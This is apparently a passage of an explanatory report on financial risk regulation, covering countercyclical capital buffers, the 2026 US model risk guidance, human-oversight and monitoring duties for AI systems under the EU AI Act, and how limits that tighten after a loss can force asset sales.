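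Another tool, the countercyclical buffer, works independently of the banks' market-risk models. Under the Basel III rules of 2010, a national regulator can require extra capital of up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when credit is growing too fast. Banks normally get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. Tying the buffer to credit growth fits the evidence that lending tends to grow after long calm periods, but regulators have to raise it while nothing appears to be wrong. US regulators kept theirs at zero throughout the expansion before 2020, so they had no buffer to release when the pandemic began.

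### US guidance on model risk

Capital rules set how much a bank must hold against losses, while guidance on model risk covers how it builds, checks and uses its models. On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced the model risk guidance in place since 2011, on which banks and their suppliers had relied heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

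The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring the model as markets, products and clients change. If performance deteriorates, a bank may need to adjust the model, rebuild it or add an overlay (a manual correction to its output). If a bank has to use a model before checking it fully, the guidance suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely.

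It also asks banks to consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions. If a bank's trading, lending and capital models were all fitted to data from the same calm years, they could fail together.

The guidance lets a bank supervise a model less closely if the bank considers it immaterial, based on the model's purpose and the amount of business that depends on it. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but a model that sets position sizes can change how much business depends on it. In the volatility example, a portfolio that was too small to matter could more than double during a calm period. The guidance addresses this by recommending that banks monitor when an immaterial model might become material.

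The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that this leaves banks to work out the controls themselves. The exclusion covers language-model forecasters and agents, whose stated confidence is often unreliable.

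A later framework for bank examiners from the OCC (2026) partly fills the gap. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, so a simple agent that can make payments may need more supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Basing controls on consequences is a good safeguard against misplaced confidence, because high model confidence is then no reason to loosen supervision. But the framework sets no fixed limits and leaves examiners to apply its considerations with judgement.

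### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets legal requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that only detect fraud. The high-risk category does not include a bank's VaR model or a fund's stock ranker.

The supplier of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the supplier's instructions. If the user has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, the user must inform the supplier and suspend use. For banks, following existing EU rules on internal governance counts as meeting the user's monitoring duty.

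The Act also requires human oversight and specifically mentions the danger that people will rely too much on a system's output. It doesn't set a calibration test or a maximum error, so a lender still has to choose its own alarm limits.

The original 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so lenders may not have to comply by the original date.

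### Selling after a shock

Limits that tighten after a loss can make the loss worse. In the volatility example, the 3% fall raises the fund's forecast from 0.425% to 0.84%, so its permitted exposure drops from 2.35 to 1.19 times its capital. Because the fund has also lost capital, it must sell about 52% of its holdings to comply.

One small fund can do this without moving the market. But if funds with $100 billion of capital follow the same rule, and every $50 billion of sales lowers prices by 1%, they have to sell about $118 billion. Those sales push prices down by a further 2.4% and may trigger another round. Something similar happened in October 1987, when investors using a strategy called portfolio insurance sold automatically as prices fell. A US presidential commission found that their selling contributed to the crash.

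Capital rules can have the same effect. Suppose a bank has no spare capital and its capital charge depends only on VaR. If its VaR doubled and its exceptions raised its multiplier from 3 to 3.5, it would eventually have to cut its positions by 57%. When JP Morgan's multiplier reached 3.5 in 2025, its trading assets were at a record $888 billion. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* warned that unwinding such large positions could create the volatility that regulators wanted to reduce. It did not report that JP Morgan had to sell, and a bank with enough spare capital would not have to.

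This is a strong objection to limits that tighten only after a shock, but it also supports setting limits during the calm. With the 0.8% volatility floor, the fund enters the fall with an exposure of 1.25 and has to sell only about 6% of its holdings afterwards. In the same example, total sales are $7 billion instead of $118 billion, and prices fall by a further 0.14% instead of 2.4%. Stressed VaR helps banks in the same way, reducing the required cut from 57% to 26% when it is set at 5%, as in the earlier example.

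The fund could also sell more slowly, but it would stay exposed for longer. If the unlimited fund made all its necessary sales at once, a second 3% fall would cost it 3.6% of its remaining capital. If it spread the sales evenly over five days, a second fall after the first day's sales would cost it 6.6%. A fund that expects its own sales to move prices may accept that risk, but a small fund has little reason to.

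Regulators can also relax their rules during a shock, as they did when they disregarded VaR exceptions in March 2020. The Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero the same month. Such relief reduces forced selling, but banks that expect it have less reason to hold spare capital beforehand. The countercyclical buffer limits this problem better than an exemption does, because banks have to build up the capital before a regulator can release it.
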